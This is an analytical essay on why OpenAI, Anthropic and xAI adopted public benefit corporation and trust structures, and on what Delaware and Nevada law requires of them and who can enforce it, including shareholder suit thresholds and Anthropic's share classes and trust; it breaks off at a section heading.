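Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, give a functional explanation for the corporate forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They note that venture capital investors in a start-up normally receive board seats and preferred shares, which carry special rights, under contracts so standard that the investors' trade association publishes templates. Founders who depart from this arrangement risk trouble with investors, so they presumably have a reason. Fan and Nguyen argue that the founders of these three companies thought AI might bring enormous benefits or destroy humanity, and designed their companies in response.

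Suppose a developer has a new model that would earn billions, and its safety staff conclude that it could help someone make a biological weapon. In an ordinary start-up, directors chosen by investors could press for release, and stockholders could replace any who refused. The PBC duty gives directors a legal reason to refuse, and a trust or nonprofit that elects them can keep them on the board afterwards.

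However, ordinary directors already have most of this freedom. Even scholars who think Delaware law puts stockholders first accept this, according to Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024). Supporters of the benefit corporation used to argue that directors lacked it, but Lynn Stout, a professor at Cornell Law School, rejected that view, the business magazine CFO (2014) reported.

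The PBC duty therefore matters mainly for a refusal that nobody could present as good for stockholders. A developer would not need it to justify delaying a model by three months for more testing, but might need it to justify never selling its best model.

Fan and Nguyen also doubt that the new structures do their job. They find "many shortcomings" in all three, and treat the resignations of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 as a sign that nonprofit control was not working. They propose that states require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee with three independent experts. An ordinary corporation could set up such a committee, so if they are right, better safety oversight is a weak reason to become a PBC. But their proposal does not change who elects the board, so stockholders who disliked the committee's advice could still replace its members.

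### Raising money

The need for capital explains why OpenAI did not remain a pure nonprofit, as Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*. Fan and Nguyen cite estimates that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million, and that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. The second figure is more than all the cash donations OpenAI reports having raised.

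This doesn't explain why a company would prefer a PBC to an ordinary corporation, which can sell shares at least as easily. For that, some investors would have to favour the form. *Substance over Symbolism* (Chang, 2024) describes growing pressure from investors who choose companies partly for their environmental and social record, and some people have suggested the PBC as an option for them. Such investors may matter to a clothing company, but the largest sums for frontier developers have come from technology companies and SoftBank, which have given no sign of wanting a PBC for its own sake.

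Investors at least tolerate the form. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its account of the trust. But investors also seem content without the form. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, when it gave up its benefit status, and Fan and Nguyen report another $5 billion that November.

### Attracting staff and customers

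A company that persuades researchers of its good intentions may be able to pay them less. Fan and Nguyen cite reports that several early OpenAI researchers turned down offers worth a multiple of what they accepted from OpenAI. By November 2023 OpenAI was reportedly offering up to $10 million to recruit a leading researcher from a rival, so even a modest discount would be valuable. But the early recruits joined a nonprofit, and may have cared about its mission or their colleagues without thinking about its legal form.

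OpenAI employees' reaction to the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is hard to reconcile with strong attachment to the company's corporate form. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They were prepared to leave a company controlled by a nonprofit for a subsidiary of an ordinary corporation.

Customers are probably even less attached. Dammann cites a survey in which 65 percent of people said they intended to buy sustainable products but only 26 percent said they did. An AI developer's legal form is also much less visible to customers than the label on a packet of coffee.

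### Protecting founders

Founders who take outside money can lose control of their companies. Fan and Nguyen mention the start-up NetScaler, where one venture capital firm eventually owned 60 percent and a founder was left with 3 percent. The PBC duty gives founders some protection, because directors can point to the mission when stockholders criticise them for passing up a profit, but shares with extra votes give founders much more.

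Companies often combine the two. Dammann examined the charters of all nineteen operating companies that had traded publicly as PBCs by the end of 2023, and found that nine had classes of common stock with unequal voting rights. Dammann also compared each of seventeen PBCs with twenty ordinary corporations, matched by size and years on the market. Unequal voting was more common among the PBCs, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

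Founder protection cannot explain why Anthropic's founders gave trustees the power to elect four of seven directors, because founders who wanted only control would have kept those seats. The founders did protect themselves from outside investors through the special share that controls the other three seats.

### Who should adopt the form, and who should leave it?

The explanations lead to different predictions. The last row gives the prediction of isomorphism, for comparison.

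| Reason for the form | Who should adopt it | Who should give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful but profitable acts | Companies that expect to face such choices | Companies whose leaders no longer expect them |
| Raising money | Nonprofits that need to sell shares; companies whose investors value a mission | Companies whose new investors dislike the duty to other people |
| Attracting staff and customers | Companies competing for people who care about the mission | Companies that no longer need the good opinion, or can leave unnoticed |
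| Protecting founders | Founder-led companies about to take outside money | Companies whose founder has secured control in another way |
| Legitimacy among peers | Companies whose respected rivals have the form | Companies whose rivals have dropped it |

xAI's exit fits founder protection well. Fan and Nguyen describe Musk as its only director, so the benefit status added little to his control. The timing of its funding round is also consistent with pressure from new investors, although nobody has shown that they asked for the change. The exit fits the functional explanation badly, because Musk has often warned that AI could be catastrophic and would presumably still have expected hard choices.

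OpenAI's 2025 move fits the need for money, and Anthropic's trust fits the functional explanation better than any other in the table. No single explanation seems to cover every developer, but with five adopters and one exit, it is easy to find a reason for each after the fact.

### When does a form reveal commitment?

Several of these reasons would also appeal to a company that did not care about its stated mission. Investors, recruits and officials may reward a company they believe is committed, but they cannot observe commitment directly. Economists analyse such problems with signalling models, which build on Michael Spence's 1973 work on how employers could learn about a job applicant's unseen ability from their education. In that model, education works as a signal if it is more expensive for less able applicants to acquire. *Watching the Watchers* (2019) describes the equivalent requirement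 for companies, that a high-quality firm must deter a low-quality one from fooling customers by imitating it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that adopting a corporate form brings any company a gain of 10 in cheaper capital, easier recruitment and public trust, but costs a committed company 4 and an uncommitted one 15. The committed company adopts the form because it comes out 6 ahead, and the uncommitted company does not because it would lose 5. Anyone who sees the form can then conclude that the company is committed.

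Now suppose that the form costs the uncommitted company only 5. That company comes out 5 ahead by adopting, the committed company still comes out 6 ahead, and both adopt. Outsiders learn nothing from the form, because both companies have it. The form distinguishes the two only if it costs less than the gain for a committed company and more than the gain for an uncommitted one. Even a form that cost both companies 9 would reveal nothing, because both would still adopt it.

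Outsiders would probably become more sceptical as imitators appeared. Suppose three of ten companies are committed, and outsiders reward each adopter in proportion to the share of adopters they think are committed. Adopting costs a committed company 4 and an uncommitted one 5. If only the three committed companies adopt, each gets the full reward of 10 and gains 6. Uncommitted companies then join in, and each of them lowers the reward for all. Once three have joined, half of the adopters are committed and the reward is 5, so a fourth would lose by adopting. The committed companies now gain only 1 each, so they have a good reason to look for a commitment that imitators would find too expensive.

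A binding promise is expensive mainly for a company that would otherwise have broken it, so the costs can differ between companies. A rule against selling a dangerous model costs a developer very little if it would have refused to sell the model anyway, but a developer that would have sold it loses the profit.

### The label and the board seats

The PBC label alone looks like the second case. To adopt it, an uncommitted company only has to pay some legal fees, write an occasional statement for its stockholders and accept a duty that leaves directors wide discretion. If the duty becomes inconvenient, a Delaware company can drop the form with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its voting shares.

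PBCs can make the label harder to imitate by writing extra commitments into their charters, and Dammann mainly asked whether they do. Only four of the nineteen required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen had such a requirement for other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write one.

Dammann nevertheless thinks the evidence should ease the fear that companies use the form only to look good. Sixteen of the nineteen had at least one of three devices: the higher voting threshold, shares with unequal votes, or B Lab certification of the company or a subsidiary. That count is generous, because unequal votes commit a company to its founders, who may change their minds, and certification covers a company's record at the time of assessment.

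Dammann also found that companies were about nine percentage points more likely to have the voting threshold or unequal votes for each earlier PBC listing their law firm had worked on. Dammann suggests that some weak charters may reflect inexperienced lawyers. This is plausible, but committed founders may also look for experienced lawyers, and nineteen companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

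A company's charter contains more information than its label as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Navelski and Munoz-Garcia (2022), in *Multiple Signals in a CSR Equilibrium*, point out that earlier models of corporate responsibility gave consumers only a yes-or-no signal, which can separate responsible firms from others but leaves out details such as how much a company spent and on what. PBC status is also a yes-or-no signal, so investors and recruits learn more by asking who elects the directors and what it would take to change that.

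Handing board seats to outsiders is much closer to the first case, because it is riskier for an uncommitted founder. Outside directors could block a profitable release or dismiss the chief executive. A committed founder faces the same possibility, but expects to agree with them on most of the decisions that matter. But a founder who lets friends fill one seat in five gives up almost nothing. The risk to an uncommitted founder depends on how many seats the outsiders fill, who chooses them, and whether stockholders can take the power back.

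The outsiders also have to be able to do the job. Fan and Nguyen worry that frequent changes among Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, could make the trust ineffective in practice, however elaborate its design. An uncommitted company could then accept such a trust without much fear, so accepting it would reveal little about the company's commitment.

OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control under pressure from two attorneys general, so the arrangement is a poor signal of what the company wanted. It could still bind OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove directors.

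### Why motive does not settle the question

A sincere founder needs investors, recruits and the tolerance of officials as much as an insincere one does. In the invented example, the committed company also adopts the form for the reward. If the reward were 3, the company would lose more than it gained by adopting the form, and would have to accept the loss or pursue its mission some other way. Dammann quotes the legal scholar Alicia Plerhoples as writing that a start-up that becomes a PBC "gains immediate legitimacy in the public eye". A founder who believes in the mission would welcome that too.

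Evidence that a founder wanted approval therefore does not show that the form is empty. Daniela Amodei recalled that investors and job applicants liked Anthropic's PBC status, but one would expect the same recollection from a sincere founder or a calculating one. Sincerity doesn't show that the form works either, because a founder who believes in the mission may still sign a charter that a later majority of stockholders can rewrite.

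### Five tests

Asking what the form does to a company is more useful than asking why the company chose it. An observer can check five things without knowing the company's motives: what the company gave up to adopt the form, how hard the form is to reverse, who can enforce it, what the company discloses, and what the company does when its mission and its financial interests conflict.

For a promise to show commitment, the people making it have to give something up. Anthropic's founders did so when they gave up votes to trustees. The founder's deciding vote that The Information reported at Thinking Machines Lab reduces the investors' power, not the founder's. A drop in profit is harder to interpret. Arikan and Tosun (2023), in *Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance*, found that private British companies with B Corp certification became less profitable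 relative to uncertified ones between 2006 and 2019. This suggests that certification is costly, but an average cannot show whether it cost uncommitted companies more. A large sacrifice does not always help the mission either. Dammann warns that directors whom stockholders cannot easily remove may use their freedom to entrench themselves.

How hard a corporate form is to reverse depends on who must agree to the change. If the stockholders alone can undo the form, it lasts only while they want it. Dammann describes how a buyer could exploit this by acquiring control of a PBC that sacrifices profits, converting it into an ordinary corporation and selling it at a gain. A form is harder to reverse if the change needs the consent of someone who would not profit from it, such as a trustee or an attorney general. Certification is easy to lose. The online marketplace Etsy let its B Corp status lapse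 in 2017, two years after going public, when investors were complaining about slow growth and high costs.

A commitment is enforceable only if someone has both the power to enforce it and a reason to do so. In Delaware, stockholders can sue over the PBC duty, but the people the company is supposed to benefit cannot. None of Dammann's nineteen charters made such suits easier, for example by promising to pay the stockholders' legal costs. Fan and Nguyen ask how anyone would measure progress toward "benefiting humanity", or prove a harm that has not happened yet. Trustees who can replace directors avoid some of these difficulties because they can vote without proving anything to a court.

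Disclosure matters because outsiders cannot reward or punish what they do not know about. According to *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023), Professor Lucas compared the reports of benefit corporations and found that companies certified by B Lab reported most extensively, followed by uncertified companies that referred to B Lab's standards. Lucas concluded that without such outside standards, the choice of form can easily become "meaningless virtue signaling". For a frontier developer, useful disclosures would include the full charter, the trust agreement, and any change to either when it happens. Fan and Nguyen were among those still describing xAI as a benefit corporation a year after it stopped being one.

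Conduct is the most important test and the hardest to apply. A decision is informative only if the mission conflicted with profit and the directors or trustees changed the outcome. Such cases are rare, and many never become public. Trustees may also have influenced a company without ever using their power, because directors may adjust their decisions to what they think the trustees want, as Fan and Nguyen expect.

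The size of the sacrifice also depends on the competition. A developer that holds back a model for six months loses some early revenue if no rival has anything comparable, but it could permanently lose customers if three rivals are about to release similar models.

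## What does benefit corporation law require, and who can enforce it?

A promise in a charter binds the company only if someone can sue over it with some chance of winning. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the relevant rules are sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation code. Delaware passed them in 2013, but its courts issued no written ruling on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors until July 2026, and the stockholders who brought that case sued over money.

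### What ordinary directors may not do

Two cases about ordinary corporations show what the PBC form changes. The first concerned Craigslist, a classified-advertising website that charged for very few of its listings. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, controlled the company, and eBay owned a minority stake. In 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares, and defended it as a way to preserve the site's culture of public service. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck the plan down because directors of a for-profit corporation must try to increase its value for stockholders. Directors can usually defend a generous policy by arguing that it is good for the company in the long run, but Newmark and Buckmaster could not, because they had admitted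 that they were not trying to maximise Craigslist's economic value.

The second case, *Revlon* (1986), arose from a bidding war for the cosmetics company. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once directors are selling control of a company, they must get stockholders the best price. Leo Strine, the judge who helped promote the PBC in 2013, later wrote that under this rule a board may not ask which bidder would be the more responsible owner: "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered."

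Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion for an AI developer and another, with a much better safety record, offers $90 billion. The board of an ordinary corporation could not accept the lower offer on the grounds that the bidder was safer.

### What Delaware asks of a PBC

Under Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a company's charter must identify it as a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The definition is broad enough that even a trivial benefit would probably qualify. It covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders, and the listed examples range from artistic to technological effects.

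Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and the stated benefit, but it also protects their discretion in doing so. A director who is well informed and disinterested, meaning free of a personal stake in the outcome, meets the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as in effect a statutory business judgment rule, after the doctrine that keeps courts from second-guessing directors of ordinary corporations. Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so an executive on the board whose shares would gain from a profitable release can still count as disinterested.

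Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts about how far the company has met the objectives, and an assessment of its success. The board therefore chooses the standards by which the company is assessed and makes the assessment itself. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

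Delaware's rules for becoming or ceasing to be a PBC used to be stricter. The old Section 363 required a two-thirds vote in certain cases, according to the appendix of a legal handbook listed by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The act that created the form (Delaware General Assembly) also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who opposed their company's conversion into a PBC, which let them demand a court-determined payment for their shares. According to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), Delaware amended the law in 2020 to make it easier for public companies to convert. Section 363 no longer sets a special vote, so a company can adopt or drop PBC status under the general rule for charter amendments, which requires approval by the board and a majority of the voting shares. The section's remaining text bars nonprofits without stock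 from merging with a PBC.

The 2020 amendments probably led more companies to become benefit corporations by making entry easier, but they also made the commitment easier to withdraw. Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024) reported experts' concern that the amendments could let OpenAI take credit for balancing profit with purpose without committing to much.

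### The first ruling

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends money to international students. At the start of 2025 it was about to break a loan condition that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned about a quarter of its common stock. They offered new money if they could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. The share price in the last funding round, in 2021, was $15.50. Conversion would raise their holding to nearly 85 percent.

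A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and bankers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Stockholders with more than half of the shares had asked for a vote but did not get one. Holders of nearly 30 percent then sued the committee, arguing that it had not searched carefully enough for a better price.

Cook (2026) dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, distinguishing what directors must aim for from how strictly a court reviews their decisions. A PBC's directors cannot have a duty to pursue only the highest price, because Section 365 requires them to balance three interests. A court might still review a sale of control more closely than usual and ask whether the balancing was reasonable. Cook left that question open because the protection in Section 365 was enough to decide the case. The plaintiffs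 had conceded that the directors were disinterested, and they had not alleged gross negligence. They also could not show that the company got nothing for what it gave up, which is roughly the standard for proving that no sensible person would have approved a deal.

Part of the reasoning will make later suits harder. Cook held that plaintiffs who claim a PBC's directors were uninformed must allege this about all three interests the directors have to balance, and these plaintiffs had alleged it only about the stockholders' financial interests. Read literally, the rule would also defeat a stockholder who alleged only that the directors were uninformed about the mission.

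Late in the case, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook replied that they had not alleged this in their complaint, and that as Delaware stockholders they had the right to ask for the company's internal records before filing it. So the court never examined whether the directors had considered MPower's students.

Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) confirm in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no earlier case law had directly addressed PBCs. The opinion supports their view that the ruling gives PBC boards significant protection, though they are not neutral, because their firm, Wilson Sonsini, advises Anthropic and Simmerman helped to design Anthropic's trust. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to. No Delaware court has yet issued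 a written ruling on a claim that directors neglected the public benefit. Musk's failed suit against OpenAI relied on the law of charitable trusts.

### Who can sue

The people a PBC is meant to benefit cannot sue over the balancing duty. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or on the company's effect on them. If a developer released a dangerous model that injured someone, the victim might have an ordinary claim for the injury, but could not sue the directors for failing to balance interests properly.

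Only stockholders can sue, and Section 367 excludes most of them. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for an ordinary derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The holder of a single share can therefore sue an ordinary corporation's directors for breach of duty, but not a PBC's directors for ignoring the mission.

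The two thresholds are equal when a company is worth $100 million, because 2 percent of that is $2 million. Above that value, a listed company is much easier to sue than a private one. OpenAI was still private in June 2026, at a reported valuation of $852 billion, so the threshold was

0.02 × $852 billion = $17.04 billion.

A pension fund with $16 billion of OpenAI stock could not have sued alone. In practice, only the OpenAI Foundation and a few very large investors, such as Microsoft and SoftBank, can. The Foundation can already replace the directors, and the investors invested for a return. Employees could in theory sue by pooling their shares, but they would need a great many.

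Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, it sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that would be $30 billion, but the listing reduced the threshold to $2 million:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,097 shares.

At the opening price of $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), the threshold falls to 17,938 shares. At the offering price, 241 people with a hundred shares each could have met it. Going public cut the value of the stock needed to enforce the mission by a factor of about 15,000, although it is usually thought to endanger a mission by bringing in stockholders who want returns. If OpenAI completes the listing it has filed for, its threshold will fall in the same way.

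Section 367 leaves the other conditions for derivative suits in place, including that the plaintiff owned shares when the alleged misconduct occurred. An activist therefore could not wait for a scandal and then buy $2 million of stock to sue over it.

### What a plaintiff could win

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff warn that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the board releases it anyway. Stockholders with enough shares could sue, but the directors would probably win if they had read and discussed the warning and had no personal stake beyond their shares. To rule against them, a court would have to find the release so unreasonable that no sensible person could have approved it. Investors would face the same obstacles if they sued because the board had refused to release the model and lost $10 billion in revenue.

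Even successful plaintiffs might collect nothing from the directors. Delaware law allows a charter to remove directors' personal liability for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance the required interests is neither disloyalty nor bad faith for this purpose unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. In a derivative suit, any money recovered would go to the company, not to the people the company had harmed.

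Plaintiffs are more likely to win a court order than damages. A judge could block a decision if the directors had a conflict of interest or failed to inform themselves. But if the directors qualify for protection under Section 365, the claim against them fails entirely, and so does any claim that an outsider helped them breach their duty. Cook contrasted this with Delaware's usual protections for directors, which may still allow claims against outsiders.

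The company's records may be more useful than a verdict to a stockholder who cares about the mission. The 2 percent rule covers actions to enforce the balancing duty, so it does not obviously apply to a request for records. But lawyers have anticipated such requests, and Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in the minutes that they considered each of the three interests. A careful board will therefore have documents showing that it considered the mission, even if it gave the mission little weight. The employers Edelman studied produced similar paperwork under equal employment law. Such documents can't show an outsider whether the mission changed the decision.

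### Nevada's stricter statute

xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada's law, which asks for more on paper. The table compares the two states, using the Delaware Code and the Nevada Legislature chapter.

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider seven factors, including workers, customers and the environment |
| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
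| Vote to enter or leave | Majority of voting shares, with board approval | Two-thirds of every class of shares |
| Who can sue over the mission | Holders of 2 percent, or of $2 million in a listed company if that is less | The company, any director, holders of 2 percent of a class, holders of 5 percent of a parent company, anyone the articles name |
| Money for failing the mission | Rarely | None |

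Nevada also lets a single director sue, and lets a company's founding documents give the same right to anyone else, such as an employee group or a charity. The board must state in an annual report whether it failed in any material respect to pursue the public benefit. Not delivering the report is grounds for a suit, and a court can make the company pay the plaintiff's legal costs if it had no justification for not delivering it.

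These rules had little effect at xAI, which reportedly never delivered a benefit report. An investor with 2 percent of a class of shares could probably have sued for one, but no such suit is publicly known. Musk was the only director, so no other director could bring a case. The two-thirds vote requirement did not stop xAI from dropping its benefit corporation status after little more than a year. Nevada's rules gave more people the power to act, but at xAI they were all insiders or investors with little reason to use it.

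### Goldblatt's objection

Delaware wrote its statute for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its 2015 charter, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, stated that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI adopted the PBC form "to legitimize profit", and that three parts of the law do not work as intended as a result.

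Goldblatt raises three problems with the benefit corporation form for companies that start with a mission. First, the protection that lets directors of an ordinary business depart from profit for the sake of a mission also covers directors of these companies who depart from the mission for the sake of profit. Second, charter clauses that remove directors' liability excuse the decisions that a mission-controlled company most needs to police. Third, a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity, combined with a newly legitimate profit motive, leaves a court no benchmark for judging how directors balance the two.

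The first point is the strongest, and the only one that depends on what the company was before it became a PBC. Not For Private Gain made a similar argument in a 2025 open letter, warning that the PBC's directors would not have a primary duty to OpenAI's charitable mission. The other two points apply equally to Anthropic, which was a PBC from the start. Its charter also names a purpose that no court could easily measure, and Section 365 treats its directors' failure to balance competing interests the same way.

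OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general also resolves part of the objection. On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, which restores its old priority in the decisions most likely to cause a catastrophe. Goldblatt's argument still holds for commercial choices, such as how far to pursue advertising or which customers to serve. Here the directors can now favour investors in ways that would have been harder to defend when the company's agreements put the mission first.

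Goldblatt doubts that a stricter statute would help much with the largest risks. Steady commercial pressure may never trigger a formal checkpoint, government compulsion can be too strong for any private company to resist, and an executive who acts alone bypasses governance entirely. In Goldblatt's view, corporate structure can still make failure visible and consequential enough for outsiders to respond. Delaware's private, self-assessed statement every two years is poorly suited to that purpose.

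### The value of permission

Defenders of the form can reply that permission matters even if nobody can enforce the duty. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommended the PBC because it gives a company clearer legal standing to put the public's benefit above its shareholders' interests. The court in MPower strengthened that argument by saying that a PBC's directors need not sell to the highest bidder. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, which advises OpenAI, summarised the directors' position as "can and must balance" in a note on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

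This permission matters most in a sale of control, where an ordinary board has the least freedom. It would let a developer's board accept the careful buyer's $90 billion offer. It adds less elsewhere, because ordinary directors can already justify most cautious decisions as good for the business. The MPower ruling comes from a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court has not yet considered the question.

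The legal scholar Michael Dorff calls benefit corporation statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, agrees with the description but judges the statutes more harshly, since at best they help companies that already want to behave well. Joo's view seems the fairer reading of the Delaware law. The law lets directors favour the mission, which is useful to directors who want to do so, but stockholders can replace them. MPower's board was as free to favour the mission as any other PBC's board, and it approved a deal that gave the two lenders the right to appoint seven directors.

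## Who can overrule management at Anthropic and at OpenAI?

At both companies the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. A majority of directors can order him to hold back a model and dismiss him if he refuses, as in any Delaware corporation. If the board sides with him when it should stop him, he can be overruled only if someone can replace the directors. At Anthropic, five trustees and seven founders share that power. At OpenAI, a nonprofit has it, although many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

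### What Anthropic's trustees can do

The trustees act through a single share, called Class T. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the five trustees vote the share as a unit, cannot sell it, and neither gain nor lose from it when the company's value changes. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus of 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the trust's purpose as helping to ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Morley, one of the trust's designers, has likewise written that trustees must ensure that the company combines profit with its mission. This job is wider than guarding safety, so a trustee who thought only about catastrophic risk would arguably be neglecting part of it.

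Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first five, which worries some outsiders. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

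The trust's membership has changed a good deal. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. Anthropic has announced the appointments of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, citing Cuéllar's background in law and international affairs. All three are eminent people with other commitments. Trustees also serve one-year terms, so one who quarrels with the others can be off the trust within months.

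The trust gained its power over the board in stages. Anthropic created the Class T stock when it closed a funding round in 2023, and tied the number of directors the trust could elect to dates and money raised. The trust was to elect a majority within four years in any event. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that its appointees now made up a majority of the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, reviewed the record on a discussion forum and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

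The trust's majority lasted less than two months. Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned in May, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. The trust had the right to four seats that summer, but the vacancy left it with three of the six directors. loops found that under the company's certificate of incorporation at that time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

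The trustees can do little beyond choosing directors. According to the reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company expressly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees can advise, and before the listing the company had to warn them in advance of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the shares, which gave them time to act through their directors. But those directors owe the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, so the trustees cannot simply tell them how to vote.

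### Five kinds of share

Anthropic rearranged its voting rights to sell shares to the public in November 2026. It has five classes of common stock and offered only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Three of the five carry no claim on profits and exist only to distribute power.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
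|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects the directors called Class T directors, a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other directors' election | No |
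| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote however many other shares exist, so an investor who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent. A founder with extra votes per share, like Zuckerberg, loses control by selling enough stock, but Anthropic's founders could sell nearly all their stock and keep their majority for as long as the Class F share remains in force.

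However, the founders control the share's votes only if a majority of those who remain agree how to cast them. Otherwise, the votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders voted. For example, if the founders cannot agree on a shareholder proposal that 60 percent of Class A votes favour, their votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. A deadlock among the seven founders would therefore let public stockholders decide the general vote, even though the structure is meant to protect the company from them.

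Amazon and Google can together own more than a quarter of Anthropic without having a vote because they hold Class N stock. Their shares generally convert to voting Class A stock when they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer's votes come out of the 49.9 percent that the public already shares, so the founders lose no voting power.

The trust and the founders together elect the whole board. Both would also matter in a sale of the company, since a merger ordinarily needs the approval of the board and of a majority of the voting power. The founders can block a merger on their own, but the trust can do so only if its directors vote together and there are enough of them to carry a board vote. The number of trust-elected directors is disputed.

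### Three directors or four?

In most accounts, including those by loops and Stokel-Walker, the trust chooses four of the seven directors. Ortutay, reporting for the Associated Press three days before trading began, describes a weaker arrangement, in which the trust directly elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three, with the founders holding a majority of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

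The two counts are probably compatible. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its October prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who together form a majority. The word "generally" allows for an exception, and the seventh seat looks like that exception. On this reading, four seats belong to the trust, but it can fill only three on its own. Reports that give the number four count seats the trust has some part in filling, while Ortutay's account adds the condition attached to one of them. The rest of this section relies on Ortutay's account because it is more detailed and fits the company's wording.

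The condition matters because four votes make a majority of seven, and a trust that can freely fill only three seats cannot replace enough directors to carry a vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" if they came to disagree with the board.

The founders do not control the seventh seat either. The trust and the committee must agree on an appointment, so each can veto the other's candidate, and neither can remove the director alone. This could produce a director who is acceptable to both sides and fairly independent of them. It could also leave the seat empty for a long time, as happened to a Class T seat in 2026 even without the committee's veto.

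Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board candidates, but exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has the power to elect most of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption. Anthropic is using it to put co-founder and president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, which limits the trust's control of the board.

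### Who can change or end the trust

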